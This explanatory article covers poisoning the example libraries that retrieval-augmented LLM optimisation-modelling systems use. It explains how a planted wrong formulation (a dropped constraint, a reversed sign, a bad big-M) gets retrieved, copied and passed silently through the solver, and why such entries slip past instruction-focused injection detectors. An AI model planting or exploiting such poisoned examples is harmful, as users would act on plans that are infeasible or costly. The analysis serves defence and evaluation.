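# Poisoned examples in retrieval-augmented optimisation modelling

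## What is a poisoned example formulation?

A poisoned example formulation is a solved optimisation problem that someone has deliberately made wrong and put where a language model will use it as a guide. Some software uses a language model to turn written planning problems into mathematics. Before the model writes anything, the software searches a collection of solved problems for similar ones and puts them in the model's prompt. If one of those solutions contains a planted error, the model may repeat it, and an optimisation program will then find a correct solution to the wrong problem.

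### A written problem and its formulation

Take a workshop that makes desks and shelving units. A desk earns £60 and takes 4 hours of labour and 2 sheets of board. A shelving unit earns £40 and takes 2 hours and 2 sheets. The workshop has 80 hours and 50 sheets this week, and its manager wants the most profitable mix. With x for the number of desks and y for the number of shelving units, the problem becomes:

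```
maximise     60x + 40y
subject to    4x +  2y ≤ 80    (hours of labour)
              2x +  2y ≤ 50    (sheets of board)
              x, y ≥ 0
```

The variables are x and y, the quantities the manager can choose. The top line is the objective, and its objective sense is whether it is maximised or minimised. The other lines are the constraints. The variables, objective and constraints together make up a formulation. This one is a linear program (LP), because it only multiplies the variables by fixed numbers and adds the results, and the variables may take fractional values. A solver is a program that computes the best values for a formulation's variables. Here it would return 15 desks and 10 shelving units, for a profit of £1,300.

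The answer came out in whole numbers by luck. With 81 hours of labour instead of 80, the best plan is 15.5 desks and 9.5 shelving units, but half a desk can't be sold. Requiring whole numbers makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must take whole-number or yes/no values. A yes/no variable might represent whether to rent a second saw.

Textbooks and software usually fix one standard layout for all such problems. *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models from Problem Descriptions* (Ramamonjison, Li et al., 2022) described an early system that suggested formulations to a user and converted every problem into a minimisation. Where the text asked for a maximum, the system flipped the sign of each number in the objective, because maximising profit is the same as minimising its negative. The convention is harmless, but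 it shows how little separates a right formulation from a wrong one. Without the minus signs, the workshop's program would still be a valid linear program, but it would look for the least profitable week.

Solvers for these problems are mature, but writing the formulation takes an expert. *OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of the commercial users of Gurobi, a leading solver, had advanced degrees. The paper's system uses a language model to turn a problem description into a decision, meaning a number for every variable. Much of the appeal of such systems is that people without advanced degrees could one day use them, but those people are also the least able to spot a bad constraint.

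### How an example reaches the model

If a prompt shows a language model two production problems with their solutions, the model tends to lay out a new one in the same way. This adaptation to examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training). AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues rely on in-context learning by including a fixed set of sample outputs in each prompt.

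A fixed set of examples cannot suit every problem. A delivery-routing problem and a stock-keeping problem need different constraints. *ORPilot* (2026) proposes a searchable library for the modelling tool of the same name, and argues that a search for each problem should return its own kind of example. Choosing material for each query and adding it to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation.

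The choosing usually works through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the general procedure. One encoder turns the query Q into an embedding f_Q(Q), and another (or the same one) turns each stored text T_i into f_T(T_i). The retriever then computes a score for every stored text,

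S(Q, T_i) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i)),

and returns the k texts with the highest scores, which is why people call this top-k retrieval. Sim is often the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a stored text is true. A wrong solution to a furniture problem resembles the workshop's query about as much as a right one does.

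The pipeline in *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process* (Roy, 2025) uses a library of 500 artificial problems, each stored as a structured description with a Python script that solves it. Suppose the workshop's manager types in the problem above. The retriever embeds the text and picks the three stored examples with the highest cosine similarity, perhaps a furniture factory, a bakery with limited oven time, and a farm dividing land between crops. A filter drops any that score below 0.70 and passes borderline cases to a small language model, which judges whether the example's structure is useful. The software then assembles a prompt from the remaining examples, the manager's text and some formatting instructions. The language model writes a formulation, then code that passes it to a solver. The solver returns 15 desks and 10 shelving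 units, and the manager plans the week's shifts around them.

Suppose someone has altered the furniture-factory example so that its solution leaves out the limit on materials. The retriever still correctly selects the example, because the factory is similar to the workshop. The poisoned example takes effect only when the model reads the prompt and writes the formulation. If the model follows the example and leaves out the board constraint, every later step still works as designed. The solver reports an optimal plan of 40 shelving units and no desks, with a profit of £1,600, but this plan would need 80 sheets of board and the workshop has only 50. This is a silent error, meaning one that leaves the program runnable and lets the solver report an optimal answer.

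A model might not drop the board limit when the manager's own text states it plainly. An example plausibly has more influence where the description says little, for instance on whether desks must come in whole numbers or whether unused stock carries over to the next week. In those cases the model still needs a convention, and the stored example supplies one.

### Other ways to corrupt the same answer

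Someone who wants the workshop to follow a bad plan could put hostile text in the problem description instead of the example library. For example, in a company where several departments send requests to one planning tool, one department might use its request to tell the model to favour its own orders. This attack, called prompt injection, works by giving the model an instruction. Its effect ends with that query unless the software saves the text.

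They could also tamper with the data a developer uses to train the model. The error would then be in the model's weights and be carried into every application that uses the model, including those that have nothing to do with planning furniture. Removing it would require changing the model again. Zou and colleagues point out that compromising a model this way is difficult when the system uses one released by a large technology company.

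A poisoned example formulation is a stored worked solution that is wrong but has the same format as the examples around it. It contains no instructions to the model, and planting it doesn't require access to training. Zou and colleagues describe injected instructions as less stealthy than their own planted texts, because earlier studies had detected prompt injection with a high success rate and few false alarms. A detector that looks for commands would miss an example whose only flaw is a missing constraint. The example also stays in the library, so it can reach any user with a similar problem long after it was planted.

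On the other hand, a poisoned example is easy to remove once someone has detected it, which is the difficult part. The weights never changed, so after the entry is deleted, the error no longer reaches the model. *ORPilot* lists this among the advantages of a library. People can correct a modelling pattern by editing a record, and they can inspect which examples the system retrieved for a given answer. There may be exceptions. *COMPASS* (2026) describes a pipeline that adjusts its retrieval according to structural judgements and solver results, so a poisoned example that ran smoothly could still affect retrieval after its deletion.

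Security bodies classify these attacks differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Submitting inputs to the model requires "query access", poisoning the training set requires "training data control", and altering documents that the system takes in while running requires "resource control". A poisoned stored example falls under resource control. However, NIST classifies the poisoning of a retrieval system's knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, together with hidden instructions in web pages and emails. OWASP, a community project that ranks software security risks, uses more categories. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, its 2026 list has separate entries for prompt injection, for data and model poisoning, and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. The previous edition's entry on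 vectors and embeddings, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers harmful content introduced through the way a system generates, stores or retrieves embeddings.

The finer distinction is useful in optimisation modelling because the remedies differ. Stripping instructions out of retrieved text is a reasonable defence against prompt injection, but it doesn't correct a "less than or equal" sign that should be "greater than or equal".

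### The chain that leads to harm

Four things have to happen before a poisoned example does any damage. It has to enter the library (call this E). The retriever has to pick it for somebody's query (R). The model has to copy the error into the new formulation (C). And the error has to go unnoticed until someone acts on the answer (U). The probability of harm on a given query is then

P(harm) = P(E) × P(R | E) × P(C | E, R) × P(U | E, R, C),

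where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the ordinary chain rule of probability. It does not assume that the four events are independent, because each factor already takes the earlier events as having happened.

Retrieval and copying correspond to the two conditions that Zou and colleagues derive for attacks on question answering. Their retrieval condition is that the planted text must be among the top k, and their generation condition is that it must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. They take entry for granted by assuming that the attacker can insert a few texts, and they count the attack as a success as soon as the model gives the wrong answer. In optimisation modelling, the attack can still fail after that point, because the code may not run, the solver may not find a solution, or a person may notice that the plan needs 30 more sheets of board than are available.

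The conditions behind each bar matter for measurement. Roy lists reversed objectives and ignored constraints among the mistakes that language models make in this work even without an attacker, so the copying factor cannot simply be the share of formulations that contain the error. To attribute the error to the poisoned example, an experimenter would have to compare that share with the same model's share when it sees a correct example or no example.

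Likewise, the last factor concerns whether this particular error gets through, which depends heavily on who is checking. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues say solutions are especially hard to verify when the code runs without error. The system of Ramamonjison and colleagues gives the user a better chance of catching the error, because the user can accept, reject or edit each part of the formulation before it goes to the solver. In their illustration, an investor's savings "should not exceed 60% of her total investment". If the system mistook this for a fixed upper limit, the user could change the constraint's type and have the expression rewritten, but only if they noticed that a share of a changing total is different from a fixed cap.

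Because every factor is at most 1, the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. The figures in this example are invented, because no published experiment appears to have poisoned the example library of an optimisation-modelling system and measured the result. If the chance of entry is 0.2, of retrieval 0.5, of copying 0.5, and of escaping notice 0.4, the product is 0.02, or one query in 50. If a careful reviewer then catches 99% of the copied errors, the last factor falls to 0.01 and the product to 0.0005, or one query in 2,000. Even if an attacker made entry, retrieval and copying certain, the product would be only 0.01. A defender can therefore concentrate on whichever link is easiest to make reliable.

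The formula gives the risk for a single query, but an example enters the library once and can then be used for many. Once the example is in the library, the factor of 0.2 no longer reduces the risk. With the careful reviewer, each similar query then has a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.0025, which means two or three bad plans on average over a thousand such queries.

A second problem is that an attacker who knows the pipeline can choose an error with several links in mind at once. This is somewhat harder in question answering. Zou and colleagues observe that a planted text identical to the question would be easy to retrieve but might not lead the model to the chosen answer, so meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. This conflict is probably weaker in a library of solved problems. Roy's retriever compares problem descriptions, and the solver script is a separate file linked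 to its description, so changing only the script would not affect the similarity score.

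## How do modelling pipelines use retrieved examples?

Published pipelines differ in what they store, which text they compare with the user's problem, and which step receives the retrieved material. Those choices determine how far the effects of a wrong example could spread. They also affect how much the language model relies on examples, and measurements of this disagree widely. Retrieval raised accuracy by 32 percentage points in one test and lowered it by 28 in another.

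### A library written by a language model

Roy describes in unusual detail how a library was made. A language model, GPT-5, wrote nearly all of it. Roy took 500 short descriptions from Text2Zinc, a collection of optimisation problems, and for each one had the model invent a professional who might face such a problem. The model then wrote a new problem to suit that person, with separate fields for the objective, variables, constraints and parameters. Finally, it wrote a Python script to solve the problem, including a small set of numbers so that the script could run on its own.

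Some scripts drew their numbers at random, which could make the problem infeasible or unbounded, so Roy had the model replace them with small fixed numbers. Roy reports at one point that every script ran successfully, but at another that the check only compiled them without running the solver, so it is unclear how thoroughly they were tested. In the stated limitations, Roy says the check covered only compilation and acknowledges that a stored script may not give an optimal or even a feasible answer.

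Compiling a Python script checks its syntax and very little else. For the workshop problem, a script that minimised profit would compile, and so would one that left out the limit on how much board is available. Running the scripts would have caught crashes but not these two errors, because the invented problems have no reference optimum (a known correct value to compare the result with). Some of the 500 solutions may therefore be wrong even without an attack, and a script altered by an attacker would pass the check just as easily.

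The search by description rests on an assumption that Roy names, which is that problems described in similar words have similar mathematical structure. That is often false. A workshop deciding how many desks to make and a workshop deciding the order in which to make them could use much the same vocabulary, but the ordering problem needs variables and constraints that the other has no use for. This is why the pipeline filters its examples through a gate, which applies two thresholds to the cosine similarity s:

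```
s ≥ 0.88           use the example
0.70 ≤ s < 0.88    ask a small language model whether its structure is useful
s < 0.70           discard the example
```

If no example passes the gate, the main model works without any. Roy chose the two thresholds by trial and left a systematic test of other values to future work. The gate checks only relevance. It does not inspect the stored solution at 0.88 or above, and in the middle band it does not prompt the small model to check whether the solution is correct.

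Each example that passes goes into the prompt as a problem with a summary of its solution. Roy tested the pipeline with Qwen 3 30B Instruct as the main model. On 25 problems from NL4OPT, a benchmark of short linear-programming word problems, accuracy rose from 40% without retrieval to 72% with it. On MAMO, another benchmark, accuracy rose from 40% to 56% on 25 easy problems and from 32% to 56% on 25 complex ones.

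These are small samples. Going from 40% to 72% of 25 problems means 18 right answers instead of 10, and the gain on MAMO's easy part is four problems. The 95% Wilson intervals overlap, at about 23% to 59% for 10 out of 25 and about 52% to 86% for 18 out of 25. Roy counted a baseline answer as correct if it came within 5.0 of the reference optimum, but required an answer produced with retrieval to come within 0.001. Using the same tolerance for both would leave the gain unchanged or make it larger.

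A more serious concern is that Roy's baseline seems to have been unusually weak, so some of the 32-point gain may reflect that weakness rather than a benefit of the examples. In *MIRROR*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what appears to be the same model without retrieval, asking it only to reason step by step. The model solved 69% of NL4OPT and 85% of MAMO's easy problems. Roy's baseline solved 40% of each, and even with retrieval Roy's system solved only 56% of the easy problems. The samples and scoring differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

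### What the retriever compares and what the model sees

Shi and colleagues built a larger and better-checked library for their system, which is also called MIRROR. They began with 1,127 problems from three existing datasets and ran MIRROR on them to fill in missing formulations and code. They kept the 652 problems whose code reached the known optimum, had a language model label each by type and subtype, and dropped those it couldn't classify confidently. That left 602 records, each with a description, a formulation and solver code.

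MIRROR is a chain of agents, meaning language models with separate prompts and jobs. One extracts the parameters, one advises on how to read the problem, one writes the formulation and one writes the code. The formulation agent and the coding agent each get their own examples from the library.

The search begins with maximal marginal relevance, a method that rewards similarity to the query and penalises similarity to examples already chosen. If Q is the query and S is the set chosen so far, the next example is the D_i that maximises

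λ · Sim(D_i, Q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(D_i, D_j), with the maximum taken over all D_j in S,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the search has already chosen a furniture factory. A near-copy of that factory, with a similarity of 0.88 to the query and 0.95 to the factory, scores 0.44 − 0.475, or −0.035. A bakery with similarities of 0.75 and 0.40 scores 0.375 − 0.20, or 0.175, and wins the place. Several near-identical entries are thus less likely to fill every slot than they would be under Roy's plain top-three rule.

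The search then filters by problem type, and a language model ranks the remaining examples. Each of the two agents receives at most two examples, or none if nothing suits. The formulation agent receives problem descriptions with their formulations, and the coding agent also receives the stored code. An error only in the stored code would therefore never reach the formulation agent, which sets the constraints. It might still affect the coding agent, though that agent's prompt also contains a finished formulation to translate.

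MIRROR also differs from Roy's design, which embeds only the description. In Shi and colleagues' pseudocode, MIRROR embeds the entire stored record, including the formulation, code and answer. Changing one sign in a record would therefore change its embedding, though probably by very little, because the sign is one character in a long text.

*Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (Rossi and Prestwich, 2026) presents SyntAGM, a system that writes its models in PyOPL. Rossi and Prestwich developed this modelling language for the purpose, so a language model can't be expected to know it, which gave them a further reason to use examples. SyntAGM's library has only 22 problems, most of them standard types such as knapsack, lot sizing and vehicle routing. Each has a description, a model and a data file. The retriever finds the three problems whose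 descriptions are closest to that of the new problem and pastes all three parts of each into the prompt word for word. The prompt also instructs the language model to treat them as guidance and to avoid copying details such as variable names.

Rossi and Prestwich describe no similarity threshold, so the prompt includes three examples however loosely they match the problem. For a problem about scheduling aircraft landings, the closest examples were about job-shop scheduling, crew pairing and stochastic scheduling. The system also puts examples in the prompt whenever it revises its draft, with a limit of five attempts. A bad constraint that the model didn't use in its first draft could therefore appear in the prompt again during revision.

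LEAN-LLM-OPT, presented in *Large-Scale Optimization Model Auto-Formulation* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds a step between the example and the final formulation. It is designed for problems whose data sits in separate files, such as a retailer's sales records. Its library holds 96 reference problems with formulations by the team's experts. One agent uses the library to identify the type of a new problem. A second uses one or more reference problems to write a workflow, a step-by-step procedure for building this type of model. A third follows the workflow, fetches the data and writes the formulation.

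In this design a stored example works as a template. If a reference problem left out a type of constraint, the workflow might leave out the step that adds it, and the last agent would be following a procedure with no sample to compare with. Some problem types have few references. The library has 24 resource-allocation problems but only five on network revenue management and three on sales-based linear programming, the formulation that Liang and colleagues use in a case study with Singapore Airlines. One bad record would make up a third of the sales-based examples.

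One of the expert examples has a sound solution but is risky to copy. A shop wants to maximise its revenue from a stock of Nike shoes, and trading starts only if total demand is at least 100. The stored formulation limits sales by stock and by demand but omits this minimum. The omission is harmless here because the listed demands add up to 146. A model that followed the same pattern for a shop with a total demand of 80 would plan sales that shouldn't take place.

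### How much the examples contribute

Shi and colleagues ran an ablation on MIRROR, removing retrieval to measure how much it contributed. Average accuracy across five benchmarks fell from 71.88% to 67.90%. More than half of that drop comes from ComplexOR, which has only 18 problems. MIRROR solved 11 of them with retrieval and nine without. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points, with losses ranging from 0.6 points on MAMO's easy problems to 4 on its complex ones.

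The effect was much larger in SyntAGM, where removing retrieval cut accuracy from 60% to 40%. Rossi and Prestwich tested it on 80 hard problems using GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model. When they removed the grammar reference, the examples, the check against the problem description and the detailed error messages together, accuracy was 10%. Restoring only the examples raised it to 42.5%, compared with 37.5% for restoring only the grammar reference.

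Retrieval mainly helped the programs run. When Rossi and Prestwich removed it from the full system, the share of programs that failed to compile rose from 18.7% to 30%, and the share that failed while running rose from 3.75% to 20%. The share that ran but gave a wrong answer fell from 17.5% to 8%. A program that crashes can't return a wrong answer, and the harder problems were presumably among those that crashed, so this fall doesn't show that the examples made the mathematics worse. The examples seem to have largely taught the model the language it had to write in, which makes these results weaker evidence that it takes its constraints from them.

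Liang and colleagues report accuracy above 76% on a new benchmark of 101 problems, and in their ablation, both the workflow and the data-handling tools contributed. That accuracy is for the complete system, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reference problems alone.

None of these tests included a planted error. They measure how much worse a model does without the help, not what it would copy from a bad example. A reasonable guess is that examples, including wrong ones, have the most influence where the model most needs them, for instance with an unfamiliar language or an unusual kind of problem.

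### When retrieval made things worse

AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues tested retrieval in OptiMUS-0.3, but its effect was inconsistent, so the final system keeps its fixed sample outputs instead. For the test, they built a library of 218 problems that OptiMUS had already formulated correctly, and they excluded the problem being solved from each search.

OptiMUS works on one clause (the objective or a single constraint) at a time, which allowed a direct comparison between retrieving clauses and retrieving whole problems. For clause retrieval, the system found the ten stored clauses most similar to the one it was writing and added them to the prompt without the problems they came from. For whole problems, it added descriptions with their objectives, constraints and formulations. It chose these problems either by the similarity of their descriptions or by the overlap of their labels, such as "scheduling"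 or "retail". It measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels two problems share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them.

| Retrieval in OptiMUS-0.3 | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Similar clauses | 83.8% | 79.6% |
| Whole problems, by description | 86.7% | 45.5% |
| Whole problems, by labels | 87.1% | 53.6% |

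On the hard problems, retrieving similar clauses raised accuracy by about six points, while retrieving whole problems lowered it by 20 or 28. The test set contains 55 hard problems, so six points is only about three of them, but 28 points is about 15, which is difficult to attribute to chance. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues conclude that every form of retrieval reduced accuracy on easy problems. That is less certain, because in their main results the same system scores 86.6% on the easy set, not 88.6%. Both whole-problem variants match or slightly exceed the lower figure, and only clause retrieval falls below it.

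They suspect that irrelevant examples distract the model, and they constructed a case to show it. The constraint was that no more than 20% of a shop's article prices can change. A linear program can't count changes directly, so a modeller introduces a yes/no variable z_i for each article i and a large constant M. If p_i is the new price and q_i the old one, the constraints are

−M·z_i ≤ p_i − q_i ≤ M·z_i for every article i, and z_1 + … + z_n ≤ 0.2n.

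The price must stay the same when z_i is 0 and can change when z_i is 1, a condition modellers express with the big-M technique. The model formulated this constraint correctly when given an example that used big-M, but not when given a randomly chosen example of another correctly formulated constraint.

Both examples were correct. This is a single case that the team hand-picked, using a model from 2024, so it may not carry over to newer models. It does suggest that poisoning experiments should compare the poisoned example with a correct one that is equally relevant, since an irrelevant example can cause errors by itself.

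The better result for clauses suggests that smaller pieces may be more useful to retrieve. DRoC, a system presented at the ICLR 2025 conference, works this way for vehicle routing, the problem of deciding which van visits which customers and in what order. Routing problems come in many combinations of delivery windows, load limits and other constraints. DRoC searches for material on each constraint separately, so it doesn't need a stored problem with the same combination.

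A constraint taken from one problem may refer to variables or data that the new program never defines. A March 2026 design, type-aware retrieval with dependency closure, addresses this by also fetching whatever the retrieved pieces depend on. A faulty definition could therefore come in with every piece that depends on it, even when its own text looks nothing like the query. In *COMPASS*, too, wording only partly determines which examples appear.

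### How far one bad record could reach

If every query retrieves k examples from a library of N, the average example appears in k/N of all queries. For SyntAGM that is 3 in 22, or about 14%. For Roy's pipeline it is 3 in 500, or 0.6%, before the gate removes any. In MIRROR, each agent receives at most 2 of 602, or about 0.3%. A bad record in a small library therefore reaches many more queries on average, although a person can read all 22 of SyntAGM's examples in an afternoon. Rates for individual examples vary considerably. In a company that mostly plans furniture production, for instance, a furniture example would appear far more often than average.

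How far an error spreads also depends on whether a pipeline retrieves whole problems or single constraints. An error in a stored problem mostly affects problems that resemble it, but a single constraint can be used in many kinds of problem. For example, the usual stock constraint sets the stock at the end of a period equal to the stock at the start, plus production, minus demand. Rossi and Prestwich mark this pattern in four of their 22 examples, including lot sizing and workforce planning. If a library stored the constraint once, as a separate piece, and someone changed the minus to a plus, the error could enter all of those kinds of problem.

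Fixed examples appear every time the system performs the task they illustrate, so an error in one would reach every user. But an attacker would have to alter the software's own prompts, because there is no searchable library to add a record to. The last column of the table is inferred from each system's design.

| Design | What it exposes to the model | Amount per query | What a planted error could reach |
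|---|---|---|---|
| Roy | Whole problems with solution summaries | Up to 3 of 500 | Problems with similar descriptions |
| Shi and colleagues (MIRROR) | Whole problems, with code for the coding agent only | Up to 2 of 602 for each agent | The formulation, the code or both, depending on which part is wrong |
| Rossi and Prestwich (SyntAGM) | Whole problems with model and data, word for word | 3 of 22 | First drafts and later repairs |
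| Liang and colleagues (LEAN-LLM-OPT) | Reference problems turned into a workflow template | One or more of 96 | Problems that share the template |
| AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, clause trial | Single objectives and constraints | 10 clauses for each new clause | Any problem with a similar clause |
| AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, final system | Fixed sample outputs and code samples | The same set every time | Every query |
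| DRoC | Material on single constraints | A separate search for each constraint | Any routing problem with that constraint |
| Type-aware retrieval | Retrieved pieces and whatever they depend on | Matches plus their dependencies | Everything that depends on the faulty piece |

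## What does a copied error do to the answer?

The damage from a copied error depends on which part of the formulation it changes and on the numbers in the user's problem. For example, the same missing constraint can spoil one week's plan and have no effect on the next week's.

### One factory, one error at a time

A factory makes pumps and valves. A pump earns £30 and takes 2 machine hours and 1 labour hour. A valve earns £20 and takes 1 hour of each. The factory has 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours a week, and a contract obliges it to make at least 10 pumps. With x for pumps and y for valves, the correct formulation is:

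```
maximise     30x + 20y
subject to   2x + y ≤ 100    (machine hours)
              x + y ≤ 80     (labour hours)
              x ≥ 10         (contract)
              y ≥ 0
```

The plans that meet these constraints form a four-sided region, and a linear program over such a region always has an optimum at a corner. The corners are 10 pumps and no valves (£300), 50 pumps and no valves (£1,500), 10 pumps and 70 valves (£1,700), and 20 pumps and 60 valves (£1,800). The last plan is the best and uses all the machine and labour hours.

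Suppose the retriever picks a stored example about another factory with the same kinds of constraint, but someone has planted one error in it, and the language model copies that error while filling in the pump factory's numbers. Only experiments can show how often language models do this, but the effect on the answer can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

| Copied error | Plan | Reported profit | What the plan means for the factory |
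|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 pumps, 60 valves | £1,800 | The best permitted plan |
| Minimise instead of maximise | 10 pumps, no valves | £300 | Permitted, but the least profitable plan there is |
| Contract reversed, x ≤ 10 | 10 pumps, 70 valves | £1,700 | Permitted, but £100 below the best |
| Labour limit missing | 10 pumps, 80 valves | £1,900 | Needs 90 labour hours and has 80 |
| Machine limit reversed, 2x + y ≥ 100 | 80 pumps, no valves | £2,400 | Needs 160 machine hours and has 100 |

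Reversing the objective doesn't change which plans are permitted, but it makes the solver choose the worst of them instead of the best. Reversing the contract turns its minimum into a maximum, while x still can't be negative. The solver's plan then makes exactly 10 pumps, which meets the real contract and breaks no other rule. But the factory earns £100 less than it could and leaves 10 machine hours idle.

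The last two errors make the plan look more profitable than it could be. Deleting a constraint can only add to the plans the solver can choose from, so the reported maximum can't fall. In this factory it rises by £10 for every hour the plan uses beyond those available: £100 for the 10 extra labour hours, and £600 for the 60 extra machine hours. A manager who compared several plans by their reported profit would tend to pick the impossible one.

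The factory's actual earnings depend on how it responds when the hours run out. If it makes the 10 pumps first and then starts on the 80 valves, its labour runs out after 70 valves. It earns £1,700, when the plan predicted £1,900 and it could have earned £1,800. With the 80-pump plan, machine time runs out after 50 pumps, and the factory earns £1,500 instead of the predicted £2,400.

Reversing the machine limit gives the same plan as deleting it, and the same is true of the labour limit. This happens whenever a limit holds profit down, because the best plan without the limit breaks it, and any plan that breaks a "less than or equal" limit satisfies the "greater than or equal" version. The reversed constraint therefore still allows that plan. Someone who saw only the plan and the profit couldn't tell whether the limit had been reversed or deleted.

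### Errors that do nothing until the numbers change

If the copied error leaves out the contract constraint, the solver still returns 20 pumps and 60 valves, for £1,800. The best plan already makes twice as many pumps as the contract requires, so the constraint is not binding, meaning that it has no effect on the plan. This is a latent error because the answer is right even though the formulation is wrong.

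Then the customer raises the contract to 30 pumps. The correct optimum is now 30 pumps and 40 valves, for £1,700. The faulty formulation still returns 20 pumps and 60 valves, for £1,800. That plan looks £100 better than the correct one but leaves the factory 10 pumps short.

The size of the contract determines what happens:

- Up to 20 pumps, leaving out the contract has no effect on the answer.
- Above 20 and up to 50, the factory gets a plan that breaks the contract, although a plan that keeps it exists.
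- Above 50, no plan can keep the contract, because 51 pumps would need 102 machine hours. The correct formulation would be infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies all its constraints, and the manager would learn that the factory had promised too much. The faulty one returns 20 pumps and 60 valves as if nothing were wrong.

The effect of reversing the contract constraint also depends on the size of the contract. If the contract is for 10 pumps, the error costs the factory £100, but the plan still meets the contract. If it is for 30, the reversed constraint is x ≤ 30, which doesn't affect the best plan, so the solver again returns 20 pumps and 60 valves and the factory breaks its contract.

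Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*, point out that two formulations can have the same optimal value for one set of numbers and different optimal values for another. They argue that a formulation should count as correct only if it is right for all the data it might receive. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove that tests that change a problem's numbers and solve it again cannot reveal whether a constraint is missing if that constraint never binds for any of the numbers tried. In the pump factory example, testing contracts of 5, 10 and 15 would not reveal the missing constraint.

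Latent errors seem to be fairly common even without an attacker. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 6,292 formulations that language models had written, along with their code. For some of the language models, up to 31.1% of the outputs that matched the known optimum still contained an error. That figure probably overstates the danger, partly because it counts errors such as redundant variables, which make a formulation bigger and slower without necessarily changing any answer.

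A stored example can contain a latent error and still have the correct answer recorded beside it. MIRROR kept only the problems whose code reached the known optimum, and a factory example with a contract of 10 but no contract constraint would have passed that filter.

### A decision to switch something on

Many planning problems include a cost that a company pays once or not at all, such as the cost of setting up a production line. Suppose a company must supply 80 units. It can make them at £2 each after paying a fixed cost F to set up its line, or buy them from a supplier at £5 each with no fixed cost. Let q be the number it makes, r the number it buys, and z a yes/no variable that is 1 if it sets up the line. The formulation is a MILP:

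```
minimise     F·z + 2q + 5r
subject to   q + r = 80      (demand)
             q ≤ M·z         (no production unless the line is set up)
             q, r ≥ 0,  z is 0 or 1
```

The constraint q ≤ M·z uses the big-M technique to link the quantity to the decision, as in the pricing example from OptiMUS-0.3. M must be large enough not to limit the quantity when z = 1, and 80 is enough here because the company never needs to make more than that.

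Making all 80 units costs F + £160, and buying them all costs £400, so the company should make them if F is below £240 and buy them if it is above. For example, it should make them for £260 if F is £100, but buy them for £400 if F is £300.

Two errors in the link affect these cases differently. One sets M to 50 instead of 80, and the other reverses the link to z ≤ q.

| Copied error | Fixed cost £100 | Fixed cost £300 |
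|---|---|---|
| None | Make 80, cost £260 | Buy 80, cost £400 |
| M = 50 | Make 50 and buy 30, cost £350 | Buy 80, cost £400 |
| Link reversed, z ≤ q | Make 80, reported cost £160, real cost £260 | Make 80, reported cost £160, real cost £460 |

With M at 50, the link caps production at 50 units, a limit the company doesn't have. The company then buys 30 units at £5 that it could have made at £2, which adds £90 to the bill. The answer looks sensible, because companies often make what they can and buy the rest. When the fixed cost is £300, the company shouldn't make anything, so the error is latent and doesn't change the answer.

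The reversed link lets the company produce without paying for the line. It allows z to be 1 only if the company makes at least one unit, but it doesn't stop production when z is 0. The solver therefore sets z to 0, plans production of all 80 units and leaves out the fixed cost. Li and colleagues describe the same absurdity in a warehouse problem, where a closed warehouse still ships goods.

When F is £100, the company still correctly makes all 80 units despite this error, but they cost £100 more than the software reported. When F is £300, the plan is wrong as well, because the company makes the units when it should buy them. Making them costs £460, which is £60 more than buying them and £300 more than the manager expected.

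So an error can corrupt the reported value, the plan, or both. A wrong reported value can be harmless. If a copied objective for the pump factory read 3x + 2y instead of 30x + 20y, the solver would report a profit of 180 but still choose 20 pumps and 60 valves. Li and Hai prove that multiplying the whole objective by a positive number never changes which plans are optimal.

A third possible error in the copied example is to treat z as an ordinary number between 0 and 1. Whether this changes the answer depends on M. Suppose F is £300. If M is 80, each unit made adds 1/80 to z, or £3.75 in fixed cost, so making a unit costs £5.75 and buying it for £5 is still better. If M is 1,000, the solver can make all 80 units with z at 0.08, and it charges only £24 of the £300. It then reports a cost of £184 for a plan that really costs £460. Both values of M are valid when z must be 0 or 1. *ReLoop* (Lian,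 Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an M of one million to link orders to yes/no variables in its reference formulation for retail problems, which is safe only as long as the variables really are yes/no.

### Which errors someone would notice

Errors that stop the program are the easiest to notice. If a stored script uses an undefined variable and the language model copies that line, the code crashes and the manager has no plan. The usual remedy is to feed the error message back to the language model and let it try again. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), this remedy deals only with pure coding errors, which make up 21–31% of failures.

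Other errors let the code run but leave the solver without an optimal plan. If the copied example left out both the machine limit and the labour limit, the pump factory's profit could grow without limit, and the solver would report that the problem is unbounded. If only one were missing, the other would still limit production and the solver would return a plan. A missing constraint is therefore harder to notice in a problem with many others.

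An error can also make a problem infeasible, but whether it does may depend on the user's numbers. With the reversed machine limit, a user with 80 labour hours gets a tidy but bad plan to make 80 pumps. A user with fewer than 50 labour hours gets an error message instead, because even a factory that made only pumps couldn't use 100 machine hours.

Some of Lian and colleagues' test problems combine extreme conditions so that one omission, such as forgetting that a shop can fail to meet demand, leaves the solver with no feasible plan. Their system treats infeasible and unbounded results as fatal and has the language model rewrite the code. An error that reliably produced either result would delay the user but probably wouldn't lead to a bad decision.

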